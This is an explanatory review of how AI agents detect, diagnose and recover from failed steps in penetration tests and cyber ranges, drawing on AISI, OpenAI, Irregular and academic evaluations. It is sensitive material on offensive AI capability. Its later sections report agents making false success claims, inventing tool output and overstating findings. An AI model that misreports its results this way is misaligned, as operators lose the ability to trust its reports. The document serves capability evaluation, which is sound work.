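# Error recovery by AI agents during multi-step offensive cyber operations

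## What an attacking agent is and what recovery means

Error recovery is everything an AI agent does after a failed step until it either makes progress again or gives up. An agent here is a language model that repeatedly issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next command. Security testers run such agents in penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses, and intruders can run the same agents without permission. Both kinds of attack involve a long sequence of steps, many of which fail on the first try, so an agent's success depends partly on its initial plan and partly on what it does when that plan goes wrong. Published evidence on error recovery goes back to 2023, when models could advise a human tester but could not run commands themselves.

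### The loop and the scaffold

A language model alone only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, picks the command out of that text, runs it on a machine and returns the output to the model. The scaffold also determines how much of the earlier commands and output the model can see, which strongly affects recovery.

The agent that comes with Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, is very simple. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes an agent that runs a command, observes the output and updates a memory holding the opening instructions and the last three exchanges. A fact found in round two is therefore gone from memory by round six, unless the model repeated it in between. The agent has to stop after 15 rounds unless it gets the task in smaller pieces.

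Most scaffolds do more than this. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 papers and found four components that recur across general-purpose systems. A planning component keeps a structured picture of the attack and splits the goal into subtasks. A memory component compresses old output and looks up security knowledge. A tool layer turns the model's choices into commands that scanners and other programs accept, and a self-reflection component checks whether the last action worked. All four affect recovery, so how persistent or forgetful a model looks can depend on its scaffold, and a published score reflects both the model and the scaffold.

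### The phases of an intrusion

Testers divide an intrusion into phases, though the divisions vary by author. The attacker usually starts with reconnaissance, finding out what machines and services exist and what they run. The attacker then gains access through a software flaw or a stolen password. This first foothold often carries few rights, so the attacker next raises privileges, for instance from an ordinary user's to an administrator's. In lateral movement, the attacker goes from one compromised machine to others in the same network. The last phase is achieving the objective, such as copying a database or taking control of the whole network.

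In practice, attackers repeat these stages, because each newly compromised machine reveals a previously hidden part of the network and reconnaissance starts again. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes human testers as searching broadly across everything exposed, then pursuing the promising paths in depth, while continually deciding which paths to drop.

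Later phases also depend on results from much earlier ones. A password found in the first hour may open a machine on the second day. If an agent misreads a scan early on, a step may fail much later, with nothing in the recent output to explain why.

### One failed login

Suppose an agent finds a username and password in a file on one machine and tries them on another, but the login fails. The password may be wrong, perhaps because it is old. The username may be right but in the wrong format, since some networks expect the organisation's name in front of it. The account may be locked after too many attempts. Or the login service may be down, in which case the agent learns nothing about the password.

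To recover from a failure, an agent must first notice it, which means only that its next output treats the step as failed. This can be difficult because a program may finish without an error message even though the login did not work, and the one relevant line may be in the middle of several pages of output. An agent that misses the failure will base its next steps on access it does not have.

The agent next has to diagnose the failure, and many login services make this hard by returning the same error for several different causes. A sensible next step is to run a check whose result depends on the cause. If the service doesn't respond to anyone, it is down, and the password may still be valid. If the same account worked an hour ago, a block is more likely than a wrong format.

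It makes sense to choose between repairing a failed step and switching route only once the agent knows why the step failed. A wrong username format is easy to fix. An outdated password has no easy fix, so the agent has to backtrack, which means leaving the current line of attack and returning to an earlier choice. Retrying blindly is a poor substitute for either, since it doesn't help during an outage and can make a block last longer.

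Finally, the agent has to remember what it learned. If the long form of the username worked on one machine, it will probably work on the next. If the account is blocked, the agent needs to remember that twenty steps later, when it finds the same password in another file and could mistake it for a new one.

Early systems skipped most of this. According to He and colleagues, the first text-only systems produced a next step whether or not the previous one had been useful. The single-agent systems that followed added retries, often running the same command under a slightly different prompt, without diagnosing the failure. VulnBot, a multi-agent system from 2025, classifies each failure as a tool error or a strategy error and responds differently to each. In the login example, this is roughly the difference between fixing the username and giving up on the password.

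The best measurements of the separate parts of recovery come from outside security. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that runs beside an agent during tasks such as online shopping and software repair. It detects a failure, diagnoses it, prompts a repair, checks over the next ten rounds whether the trouble has stopped, and stores a lesson only if it has. The monitor detected 939 failures, and by its own count the agent got past 81.7% of them. The rate was 92.6% for commands in a form the environment could not execute, and 64.0% when the agent was repeating itself or had stalled. On long software-repair tasks, it was 34.0%.

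These percentages need some care because they leave out every failure the monitor missed, and human annotators agreed with its verdicts on recovery in 81.8% of the cases they checked. The model was also small, with about nine billion parameters, so the percentages are a poor guide to what the strongest models do. Their ordering is more believable, and it fits the login example. The environment returns an error immediately after a malformed command but gives no sign that the last fifteen password attempts were pointless.

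A second experiment in the same work tests cause and effect more directly. Ji and colleagues took 200 moments at which the monitor had intervened on a stalled or badly grounded agent, and ran each one twice from the same state, once with the monitor's guidance and once without. The agent recovered in 60.5% of cases with guidance and 33.5% without it. The final score improved less often. With guidance, it was higher in 74 of the 200 pairs, lower in 25 and equal in the rest, so getting past an error is clearly not the same as finishing the task.

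Remembering past failures can also lower an agent's performance. When the researchers deleted the lessons about past failures from notes that another system always showed the agent, the average score on the shopping tasks rose from 0.335 to 0.391. A rule such as "after a refusal, try the other username format" helps when the format is the problem, but during an outage it only produces more failed logins.

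### Puzzles and ranges

Evaluators test attacking agents mainly in two kinds of environment, which require very different amounts of recovery. A capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a security puzzle solved by retrieving a hidden string, called the flag. A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines on which an agent can attempt a whole attack.

Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained why the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, was moving from capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs) to cyber ranges. CTFs are easy to grade because a program only has to compare two strings. But a typical CTF has a handful of small virtual environments on a flat network, where each is visible to all the others, with few red herrings and little need for reconnaissance. The institute's ranges have firewalls between groups of machines and a mix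 of operating systems. An agent may have to backtrack, or use a weakness it found in one part of the network to attack another.

A failure also means different things in different settings. The designers of a CTF guarantee that a solution exists, usually on a target they have already pointed out, so an agent that fails should try something else on the same target. On a range, the agent may be attacking the wrong machine. Failure is even harder to interpret on real systems because they may contain no exploitable flaw, as Deng and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper.

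Pass-or-fail grading hides nearly all of this. An agent that completes every step except submitting the flag scores zero, the same as one that never started. On a cyber range, graders can count completed steps instead. "The Last Ones", a simulated company network from AISI, has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete them, while the abstract of AISI's paper on its ranges, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, gives 14 hours. The paper also covers a 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

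A rough calculation shows why recovery matters so much in long attacks. Suppose that each of 32 steps works first time with probability 0.95, independently of the others, and that one unrepaired failure ends the run. The chance of finishing is 0.95 to the power of 32, or about 19%. If the agent can recover from a failed step with probability *r*, each step succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05*r*. Recovering from half its failures raises the chance of finishing to about 44%, and recovering from nine in ten raises it to about 85%, even if its first attempts are no better. Real steps are not independent, and a network may offer several routes, so these figures are not forecasts. Tests do show a gap between performance on individual stages and on whole attacks, however. On PentestEval, a benchmark cited by He and colleagues that grades the stages of a penetration test separately, agents averaged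 0.41 out of 1 on the stages, while fully autonomous agents completed fewer than 6% of whole attacks.

### PentestGPT and the lost thread

Research on the subject began in August 2023, when *PentestGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examined how far general-purpose language models could carry out a penetration test. The team presented a fuller version at the USENIX Security conference a year later (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They took 13 deliberately vulnerable machines from two training platforms, split the known solutions into 182 subtasks, and tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard on them.

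None of these systems could run commands. A certified human tester typed in whatever the model proposed, including obvious mistakes, and reported the result without comment. However, the testers corrected instructions that failed only because they suited an older version of a tool, so people did some of the error recovery.

GPT-4, the best of the three, completed 95 of the 182 subtasks but compromised only 5 of the 13 machines. The models could run a scan, read its output and propose a reasonable next move, but they could not keep track of the whole test. Lost context was the most common cause of failure that the researchers recorded over 195 trials, with 74 mentions, compared with 55 for false commands and 45 for deadlocks. The full list of causes adds up to more than 195, so some trials must have had several. The models also kept pursuing whatever had come up most recently. Breaking into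 one machine required using two services together, one that accepted uploaded files and one that displayed them. GPT-4 found the upload weakness but never connected it with the other service.

The researchers' remedy, also called PentestGPT, was an early scaffold. One model session kept a written tree of the test, with every task marked as done, failed or still to do. A second session turned the chosen task into commands, and a third condensed the output. Using GPT-4, the system compromised 8 machines, but none of the hard ones, and completed 138 subtasks, compared with 87 for GPT-4 alone. Earlier in the paper, the count for GPT-4 is 95, which would make the gain smaller than the reported 58.6%.

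Without the session that kept the tree, the system completed 74 subtasks, fewer than plain GPT-4. Deng and colleagues attribute part of this drop to the remaining components, whose long output cluttered the conversation once nothing was organising it, so the drop doesn't reflect only the loss of an external memory.

GPT-4 could take into account at most 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, a limit called its context window, and a single scan could use up thousands of them. In their 2026 paper, Deng and colleagues class small context windows among the limits that newer models have largely overcome, but they still found that agents lost track of passwords discovered earlier in the same run.

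### Who does the recovering

In 2023, humans did much of the recovery. *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) describes a demonstration in which PentestGPT's author worked out, with no help from the model, that a firewall was making a tool fail repeatedly. This was the diagnosis step from the login example, and a person without security training would probably have been stuck there.

Evaluators care about recovery mainly because it reduces an agent's dependence on experts, who are scarce. An agent that stops at every unexpected refusal needs an expert to help it continue. If it can recover on its own, someone with much less skill can run it, or run many copies at once. On AutoPenBench, a set of 33 penetration-testing tasks, an autonomous agent solved 21% and a version with human assistance solved 64%, according to He and colleagues. The gap does not measure recovery alone, since a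 human assistant can supply a better plan as well as a way out of a dead end. Ghanem describes how AISI uses such help to measure how close an agent is to a solution, with a specialist giving hints between the agent's commands.

Help Net Security's *PentestGPT* (2026) reports that the current PentestGPT no longer has a human in the loop. It runs its own tools and chooses what to try next. OpenAI's safety rules, as described in its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), rate a model "Critical" if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. An agent that needs a human to rescue it can do neither. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that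 by December 2026, two OpenAI models had compromised a hardened range without human help.

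## Telling planning failures from recovery failures

In a planning failure, the agent chose a route that could not have worked, or had no workable route at all. In a recovery failure, a workable route existed, but the agent did not get past an error, a dead end or a loss of information. Better error handling does little for an agent that never had a workable route, so predicting how much it would add to an agent's abilities requires knowing how common each kind of failure is.

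### What a success rate leaves open

Suppose two agents each complete 20% of the attacks they attempt. Agent X always finds a workable route but gets past the errors on it only 20% of the time. Agent Y finds a workable route only 20% of the time but then always gets past the errors. The success rate is the product of these two probabilities, so the rate alone doesn't show which one is low. A scaffold that doubled X's chance of getting past errors would double its success rate, but the same scaffold wouldn't help Y, which already gets past them whenever it finds a workable route.

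The evaluator's rules also make it harder to tell planning failures from recovery failures. AISI has pointed out that measured success rates depend on the computing budget for each run, so an agent may score zero only because its budget ran out while it was correcting an error.

Repeated attempts have the opposite effect. OpenAI scores its cyber ranges mainly by the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. If an agent solves a scenario once in 30 trials, a random 12 of those trials have a 40% chance of including the success, so a very unreliable agent can get a respectable score. Starting over then partly substitutes for recovering from errors within an attempt.

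### Reading the logs of failed runs

The most direct way to tell planning failures from recovery failures is to read what the agent did. For their 2026 paper, Deng and colleagues collected the logs of 200 failed runs, 40 from each of five open-source attack systems. Two researchers independently labelled the cause of each failure and settled their disagreements by discussion. The paper doesn't report how often they agreed before the discussion, so it is hard to know how reliable the labels are.

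The researchers sorted the failures into two broad types. In Type A failures, or "capability gaps", the agent describes the right approach but fails to carry it out, for instance because it lacks a tool or writes a malformed command. In Type B failures, or "complexity barriers", the agent has adequate tools and knowledge, as its earlier successes in the same run show, but loses track of how to proceed. Type A made up 42% of the sample and Type B made up 58%.

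The mix of failures changed sharply with attack length. On XBOW, a set of 104 web security challenges that typically take one to three steps, 68% of failures were Type A. On GOAD, a simulated company network of five machines where an attack takes five to ten steps, 79% were Type B. The overall split of 42% Type A to 58% Type B therefore depends on how many logs came from each test, and with enough additional web challenges, Type A failures would have outnumbered Type B.

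Deng and colleagues checked the labels by trying to fix the Type A failures. They gave one of the five systems, the original PentestGPT, documentation for the tools it had been missing, and its completion rate on XBOW rose from 27% to 38%. The documentation therefore fixed only about 15% of failures (11 of every 73), although 68% of failures on that benchmark were supposedly fixable with better tooling. Documentation is only one kind of tooling, which may explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that a failed run can contain more than one obstacle. For example, an agent may get a command right and later forget a password.

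A separate ablation, an experiment that adds or removes one component, fits the labels better. Improved tool interfaces raised completion on XBOW from 54% to 68% for an agent built on a newer model, but on GOAD the agent compromised two machines with or without them.

Deng and colleagues also report that the Type B failure rate fell from 58% to 27%, with the Type A rate unchanged, after they gave agents a running estimate of how difficult each line of attack was. This estimate is central to their newer system, PentestGPT v2. The figures appear only in the paper's introduction, without a description of the runs behind them. For the Type A rate to stay the same, both percentages must be shares of the original number of failures, because if 27% were a share of the remaining failures, the Type A share would have risen from 42% to 73%. Of every 100 runs that used to fail, 42 would still fail for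 Type A reasons, 27 would fail for Type B reasons, and 31 would succeed. Type B would then still account for 39% of the remaining failures.

A drop of that size suggests that agents were wasting a lot of effort on hopeless routes. It doesn't show whether they were choosing routes badly or abandoning them too late, because a difficulty estimate helps with both.

Reading logs by hand also limits how many runs an evaluator can study. Ghanem suggested having automatic graders review the runs and summarise where agents get stuck, which becomes useful when there are hundreds or thousands of runs. An automatic grader would still need categories that match the evaluator's question.

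### Sorting the 200 failures again

Type A and Type B don't separate planning failures from recovery failures, because both include failures to recover. For example, an agent that sees a syntax error in its command and never corrects it has a Type A failure, while one that keeps pursuing a dead end has a Type B failure.

Deng and colleagues divide the two types into six subcategories, which can be sorted again according to whether a workable route existed.

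| Subcategory | Type | Share of failures | Planning or recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing tool or incorrect syntax | A | 26% | Ambiguous: recovery if the agent could have corrected the command or found a substitute tool, otherwise planning |
| Misread output or missing knowledge | A | 16% | Ambiguous: recovery if the agent misread a result, planning if it didn't know a technique it needed |
| Context forgetting | B | 18% | Recovery |
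| Premature commitment | B | 16% | Recovery, once the route has turned out to be a dead end |
| Exploration-exploitation imbalance | B | 12% | Planning |
| Multi-step chain failures | B | 12% | Ambiguous: recovery if the agent lost an earlier result, planning if it never saw how the results fitted together |

Context forgetting is the easiest to classify. An agent that forgets a password it has already found was on a route that would have worked, so this is a recovery failure. Exploration-exploitation imbalance, in which the agent keeps scanning and never attacks, is a planning failure because the agent hasn't chosen a route and nothing has broken that it could repair.

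How to classify premature commitment is more debatable. Deng and colleagues use the term for agents that go deep into one line of attack without enough reconnaissance and miss easier alternatives. The first choice is a planning mistake, but the agent can still succeed if it turns back in time, so the run fails because the agent doesn't backtrack. Someone who blames the first choice would count these 16% as planning failures.

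If premature commitment counts as a recovery failure, 34% of the failures were recovery failures, 12% were planning failures and 54% could be either. Recovery failures therefore made up between 34% and 88% of the sample. The true share is probably well above 34%, because Type A failures by definition involve an agent that had described the right approach. The range is still very wide, even though these are the most detailed labels available, so the Type A and Type B totals provide little information about recovery.

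Better labels would only partly help to tell planning failures from recovery failures. To call something a recovery failure, an annotator has to decide that the agent had a workable route, but a log records only what the agent did. Finding out what would have happened if the agent had fixed the broken command takes an experiment.

### Supplying part of the answer

An evaluator can give the agent part of the solution and see whether it completes the rest. If the agent fails alone but succeeds when told the route, it lacked a plan. If it still fails, the problem is in carrying out the plan, which includes recovering from errors.

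*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) builds this comparison into its 40 puzzles by splitting each one into an ordered series of questions. In a puzzle about a login page, the agent must identify the file containing the account details, the file containing the flaw, the flaw itself, the kind of input that gets past the check and, finally, the flag. An agent gets five rounds and one answer per question, then moves on whether or not it was right. Because the last question is the same as the original task, the researchers could compare how often agents found the flag with and without the earlier questions.

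However, the questions in the guided version give the agent a plan and also correct some of its mistakes, and both ought to help. On the login puzzle, GPT-4o failed the question about which file contained the flaw. The next question included the correct file's name, and GPT-4o went on to find the flag.

Guidance helped surprisingly little when models had one attempt per puzzle. Across all eight models, it raised the number of flags from 31 to 35 out of a possible 320. Four models improved, three got worse and one stayed the same. Llama 3.1 405B gained the most, going from 7.5% to 15%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model without guidance, fell from 17.5% to 15%. One puzzle is worth 2.5 percentage points, so most of the changes are a single puzzle gained or lost.

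In a further set of runs, Zhang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o three attempts at each puzzle on four scaffolds and counted the best result. These runs are more informative because luck mattered less. Guidance raised the score in six of the eight combinations of model and scaffold and left it unchanged in the other two. Without guidance, no model solved a puzzle that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes, but with it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one that had taken 2 hours and 3 minutes.

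On some hard puzzles, agents lacked only the right idea, but on others the idea wasn't enough. The questions for the hardest puzzle pointed to the right technique, yet no model managed to carry it out. Across all the puzzles, OpenAI's o1-preview answered 46.8% of the questions correctly but found only 10% of the flags.

The comparison is flawed because guided agents can get more chances to fix errors. An unguided agent has 15 rounds in total, while an agent with five questions has up to 25, so part of any gain may come from the extra rounds.

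OpenAI ran a finer version of this experiment in 2025. The system card (a safety report published alongside a model) for o3 and o4-mini, from April, covers two cyber ranges. One imitates the network of a small online retailer, where the agent has to get from its starting machine to sensitive data in cloud storage by way of an unprotected internal server and the web shop. The other is a simpler exercise on two machines. OpenAI ran both ranges in three configurations:

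- In the plain version, the agent received only the goal and a key for logging in to the starting machine.
- With hints, the agent also received a rough plan, including which parts of the network mattered and roughly in what order.
- With solver code, the agent received part of a working program for the attack.

No model solved either range in the plain version or with hints. With solver code, o3 and o4-mini solved both fairly reliably. Hints did help agents reach many more of the intermediate milestones that OpenAI recorded, an effect that pass-or-fail results alone would not show.

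OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, describes where the runs on the retailer network stalled. Without help, models found the internal server and the web shop but rarely got further. With hints, they reliably found the shop's login page and its password but could not find a way to run their own code on the shop's server.

Comparing the plain version with the hinted version isolates the effect of having an overall plan. On the retailer network, the lack of a plan explains why agents stalled early but not why they stalled later. The comparison between hints and solver code is much harder to interpret, because an agent given the code no longer has to find the right flaw, write the attack, or fix most of the errors in a first attempt. An agent that tries the right flaw but can't fix its failing program has a recovery problem, while one that never finds the flaw has a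 planning problem within a single step of the plan it was given. OpenAI's description fits a failure to find the flaw better, but the milestones are too coarse to be sure.

Milestones can also mislead. ChatGPT agent identified the shop's username more often than the other models, but OpenAI thought it had probably guessed the name by brute force rather than breaking into the server that held it. OpenAI also left some necessary steps out of the milestones because it could not reliably detect them in the logs.

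By August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, OpenAI had expanded the test to five scenarios and dropped the solver code because it made the task too easy. The larger GPT-5 model, gpt-5-thinking, solved nothing without help and occasionally solved two of the easier scenarios with hints. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini solved one easy scenario twice in 30 trials without help and consistently with hints. It was also the first model to solve the retailer network, again with hints. OpenAI said gpt-5-thinking probably did worse because it typically kept its runs shorter.

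If that explanation is right, the same hints helped an agent more if it kept going. A plan and persistence in following it multiply each other's effect, as the two probabilities did for agents X and Y, so it makes little sense to attribute a fixed share of the failures to planning and the rest to recovery.

A hint at the start also cannot show whether an agent would have recovered from a particular error. Testing that requires giving help after the error. Ji and colleagues did this outside security by replaying stalled runs with and without guidance. The hints AISI's specialists give during a run also come late enough, but Ghanem describes the findings from them as qualitative. None of the Cybench or OpenAI comparisons starts from the moment of failure.

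### Comparing single skills with whole attacks

Evaluators can also test the skills separately and see whether an agent that has them all can complete an attack. PentestEval does this for the stages of a penetration test, as does Irregular, a company that tests models' attacking abilities for AI developers, with more recent models. Irregular's Atomic Challenges each test a well-defined task in network attack, vulnerability research or evasion of security tools, and its CyScenarioBench consists of multi-stage attacks.

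Models have scored much higher on single tasks than on scenarios. According to Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex averaged 80% on single tasks in vulnerability research and exploitation but did not complete any scenario. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the later GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on single network tasks and 27% on the scenarios, while GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% and 59%.

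Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes a benchmark that separates the abilities involved by testing agents at three nested levels. Irregular builds the tests by turning real incidents into attack trees, which are branching diagrams of the steps open to an attacker and what each one requires. The task level tests one isolated skill. The path level tests a sequence of steps along one branch, so the agent has to plan and keep track of earlier results. The campaign level tests a full attack with several possible paths and obstacles, and Irregular expects to measure adaptation and recovery at this level.

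Comparing results across all three levels would help show where an agent has difficulty. An agent that did well on tasks but badly on paths would have trouble linking steps together. One that did well on paths but badly on campaigns would have trouble choosing between branches or dealing with obstacles. The benchmark also records kinds of failure, such as wrong turns at a branch, dead-end plans and inadequate troubleshooting. But Irregular's reports on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra give only an overall average and the number of scenarios solved at least once, with no breakdown by level or kind of failure.

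Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models cannot learn them from the internet. This makes the scores a more credible measure of how agents handle unfamiliar networks, but outsiders cannot check how many steps a scenario has or where agents fail. Irregular describes its measurement of how errors build up over long runs as coarse. The benchmark also changes over time. Irregular's earlier *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported scores of 98% on network tasks and 28% on 11 scenarios for the same model, compared with 94% and 27% in the later report.

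The open-weight model GLM-5.2 solved no scenarios, but Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* notes that it often completed reconnaissance or an early stage of the attack and then failed to build on that progress. This sounds more like poor recovery or lost information than a lack of ideas, though a bad choice of next step would look much the same from outside.

Two objections apply to the whole comparison. First, single tasks can also require recovery. GLM-5.2 solved three that required it to adapt when its first approach failed, so a high single-task score already reflects some ability to repair errors, at least over short stretches. Second, the scenarios may need skills that the network tasks don't cover. CyScenarioBench includes security tools that react to the attacker, and on single evasion tasks GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 51% and GPT-6 Astra 52%. Agents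 may therefore fail some scenarios because they get caught. However, evasion cannot explain the improvement between the two models, because the evasion score barely changed while the scenario score more than doubled.

Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a scoring scheme that could eventually help distinguish planning failures from recovery failures. It rates the difficulty of every step before any model attempts the scenario. Two skills with scores a and b combine into ln(e^a + e^b − 1), so the harder one dominates, and two skills at 3.0 give 3.7. The same formula, extended to more terms, combines the step scores into a scenario score. The scheme then divides a separate score for planning and orchestration by five and adds it to the scenario score.

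The worked example is a ten-step operation modelled on a Russian espionage group. Its hardest step scores 3.4 ("easy"), but the whole operation scores 5.4 ("medium"), of which orchestration contributes 0.84. If an agent completed the hardest steps of such an operation and then failed at an easier one, lack of skill would be an unlikely explanation. But the scheme rates difficulty for humans and has no separate score for recovery.

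### How much of the gap is arithmetic

Some gap between success rates on single tasks and on whole attacks is unavoidable, because small error rates compound over a long chain. In the 32-step attack, an agent that gets each step right the first time with probability 0.9 finishes 3.4% of its attacks if it never recovers from a failure. If it repairs 80% of its failures, each step succeeds with probability 0.98, and it finishes 52%.

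As before, the calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that one unrepaired failure ends the attack. It also assumes that the agent is equally likely to repair any failure, and that repairs use none of the budget and never make matters worse. Assuming independence makes the result too pessimistic, because failures with a shared cause tend to cluster in the same runs and leave more of the other runs intact. The assumptions about repair make it too optimistic, because a locked account, for example, can block later steps as well.

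Even with these simplifications, the calculation shows that an agent can do well on individual skills and poorly on full attack chains without planning badly. The agent in the example always has a workable route, but it fails almost every attack unless it can recover from errors. The final score alone doesn't show whether an agent can recover, because an agent that gets 98% of steps right the first time and never repairs an error also finishes 52% of its attacks.

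The same problem affects GPT-5.6 Sol's results. A success rate of 94% per step and 27% per scenario would fit either 21 independent steps with no recovery or 42 steps if the agent repaired about half of its failures. Nobody outside Irregular can tell which is closer to the truth without knowing how long the scenarios are.

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the single network tasks but completed 59% of the scenarios. If its success on single tasks carried over to every step, it would complete every scenario. Its failures must therefore come from steps that the network tasks don't represent, or from problems that arise only when steps are combined.

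Agents also fail at scenarios that they solve in other attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once, with an overall average of 59%. If it made the same number of attempts at each scenario, it failed in about 34% of its attempts at those nine. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 7 of 11 scenarios in the earlier report with an average of 28%, the same calculation gives a failure rate of about 56% on those seven. A complete lack of some skill cannot explain these failures, but an unreliable skill could. The agent may have chosen a worse route in some failed runs than in its successful ones, and in others it may have started on the right route and then made a mistake. Distinguishing these cases would require the logs of the individual runs.

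## Failures reported as successes, in tests and in the 2025 espionage campaign

An agent cannot recover from a failure it does not detect. It may then make a false success claim, reporting to the operator a result it did not obtain, such as a working password.

Overlooked failures make long attacks much less likely to succeed. In the earlier 32-step example, an agent that gets 95% of steps right the first time and repairs nine in ten of its failures finishes about 85% of its attacks. If the same agent overlooks one failure in five and repairs nine in ten of the rest, it finishes about 64%.

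### How agents overlook failures

The simplest way for an agent to report a failure as a success is to misread a tool's output. A network scan can list a service as open even though it rejects every login, and a web server can return an otherwise normal page with a message that access was denied. Deng and colleagues group misread output with missing knowledge in their failure labels, so the labels don't show how common misreading is on its own.

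Even rare misreadings can make a large share of an agent's reported successes false, because most of what an attacker tries doesn't work. Suppose an agent tries stolen passwords in 200 combinations of account and machine, and five of them work. If it recognises all five but mistakes 2% of the 195 failures for successes, it reports about nine working logins. About four of those are false, even though the agent judged 98% of its attempts correctly.

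Some agents invent a command's output. A language model continues text, and the text of a run alternates between commands and results. After writing a command, the model may also write a plausible result before the scaffold has run it. If the scaffold keeps that text, the invented result looks much like the real ones, and the agent bases its next step on it.

A guess can also end up recorded as fact. Suppose an agent finds a file with what might be an administrator's password and notes "probably the administrator's password, untested". The scaffold later shortens the entry to "administrator's password". Thirty steps on, the original file has dropped out of the context window. When a login fails, the agent looks for a wrong username format or a blocked account instead of questioning the password, because its notes no longer mark it as a guess. Written memory, which PentestGPT introduced to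 stop models losing track of earlier work, preserves mistakes as well as discoveries unless each entry also records how the agent knows it.

### Invented output on security puzzles

EnIGMA, a puzzle-solving agent from 2024, sometimes wrote lines of tool output without having called any tool. Its developers named this "soliloquizing". The agent could keep interactive programs such as debuggers open between commands, and it summarised output too long for the context window. According to He and colleagues, it solved 13.5% of the 200 puzzles in NYU CTF Bench, more than three times the previous best.

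He and colleagues point out that solve rates cannot detect this behaviour. An agent that invents a result scores zero if it never finds the flag, like any other failed agent, and gets full marks if it notices the mistake and finds the flag anyway. To detect invented results, a grader has to compare the transcript with the commands the scaffold actually ran.

A scaffold can partly fix this by discarding everything the model writes after its first command, so that only real output enters the transcript. The model can still misdescribe that output in its next message. The finding is also about models from 2024, and the survey gives no rate for them or for later models.

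People can pass on invented results too. In 2024, Jason Clinton, then chief information security officer at Anthropic, which develops Claude, wrote that the company's Opus model could find complex vulnerabilities in source code with trivial prompting. The security researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that the model appeared to have invented both the bug and its patch, according to the technology news site The Stack. Clinton answered that his post was meant for a broad, non-expert audience. Since a specialist missed the problem when the bug and fix looked plausible, less expert operators may well miss such problems too.

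### ARTEMIS beside ten professionals

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) allows a direct comparison of false claims by agents and by people. Ten security professionals and several agents looked for vulnerabilities in a large university's live computer science networks, which contained about 8,000 machines. The researchers then worked with the university's IT staff to assess and fix what the testers had reported.

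The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, has a supervisor that assigns tasks to sub-agents and a triage module that checks each finding before submission. The team ran one version that used GPT-5 throughout and another that rotated several models as supervisor and used Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. For comparison, they also ran CyAgent, the simple agent that comes with Cybench. The counts below come from the paper's appendix, which lists findings with a verdict on each.

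| Tester | Submissions | Valid | Invalid | Duplicate | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten professionals together | 71 | 69 | 1 | 1 | 97% |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 82% |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 55% |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 57% |

The two versions of ARTEMIS together had 6 invalid findings out of 22 (27%), compared with 1 out of 71 for the ten professionals, eight of whom had no submission rejected. The difference is too large to be explained by chance, even though each version ran only once. Each version's own percentage is much less certain, because a single finding changes it by nine points.

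An invalid finding is not always a false success claim, because the agent may have described what it found correctly and only been wrong to call it a vulnerability. Judging by their titles, this may well be true of three of the GPT-5 version's four invalid findings, which concerned a web application that anyone could open, or its monitoring pages. In the fourth, the agent claimed that a device for controlling computers remotely had accepted its factory-set password. The other version also claimed access in both of its invalid findings, to a database in one and to several systems through a reused password in the other. On this reading, 3 of the 22 submissions were false success claims. The agents had rated all three as high or critical, so these were among the results an operator would want to act on first.

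Lin and colleagues explain how ARTEMIS wrongly reported that a factory-set password worked. The server rejected the login and sent the agent back to the login page. That page loaded normally, so the server returned the status code 200, which means only that it had handled the request. A person using a browser would have seen the login form again and known the login had failed, but ARTEMIS worked from the command line and took the code as proof of success.

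The triage module was meant to stop false claims like this one. It checks that a finding is relevant, in scope and new, then tries to reproduce it, and returns it to the supervisor if it can't. But a repeated login attempt would have produced the same code and the same login page. If the module interpreted the code the same way, as seems likely, it would have repeated the mistake and counted the result as confirmation.

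The researchers say that triage greatly reduces the risk of false positives, but they did not run ARTEMIS without it. The results in the table do not support this claim either, since GPT-5 had a higher share of valid findings in CyAgent, which has no triage module. The comparison is partly unfair to ARTEMIS because CyAgent mostly reported outdated software and missing security settings, which are easy to get right because a scanner detects them directly. An agent that attempts more difficult attacks has more chances to misjudge the result.

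People and agents also recorded uncertainty differently in the logs. One of the strongest professionals tested a mail server and noted that it was unknown whether the message had been delivered, though the server did not seem to have rejected it. The participant then tested the server directly and confirmed the weakness. An ARTEMIS sub-agent that had completed a scan reported "mission status: successful" and listed targets for immediate exploitation. The directory service at the top of its list was indeed open to anyone, but the report did not distinguish what the sub-agent had tested from what it expected.

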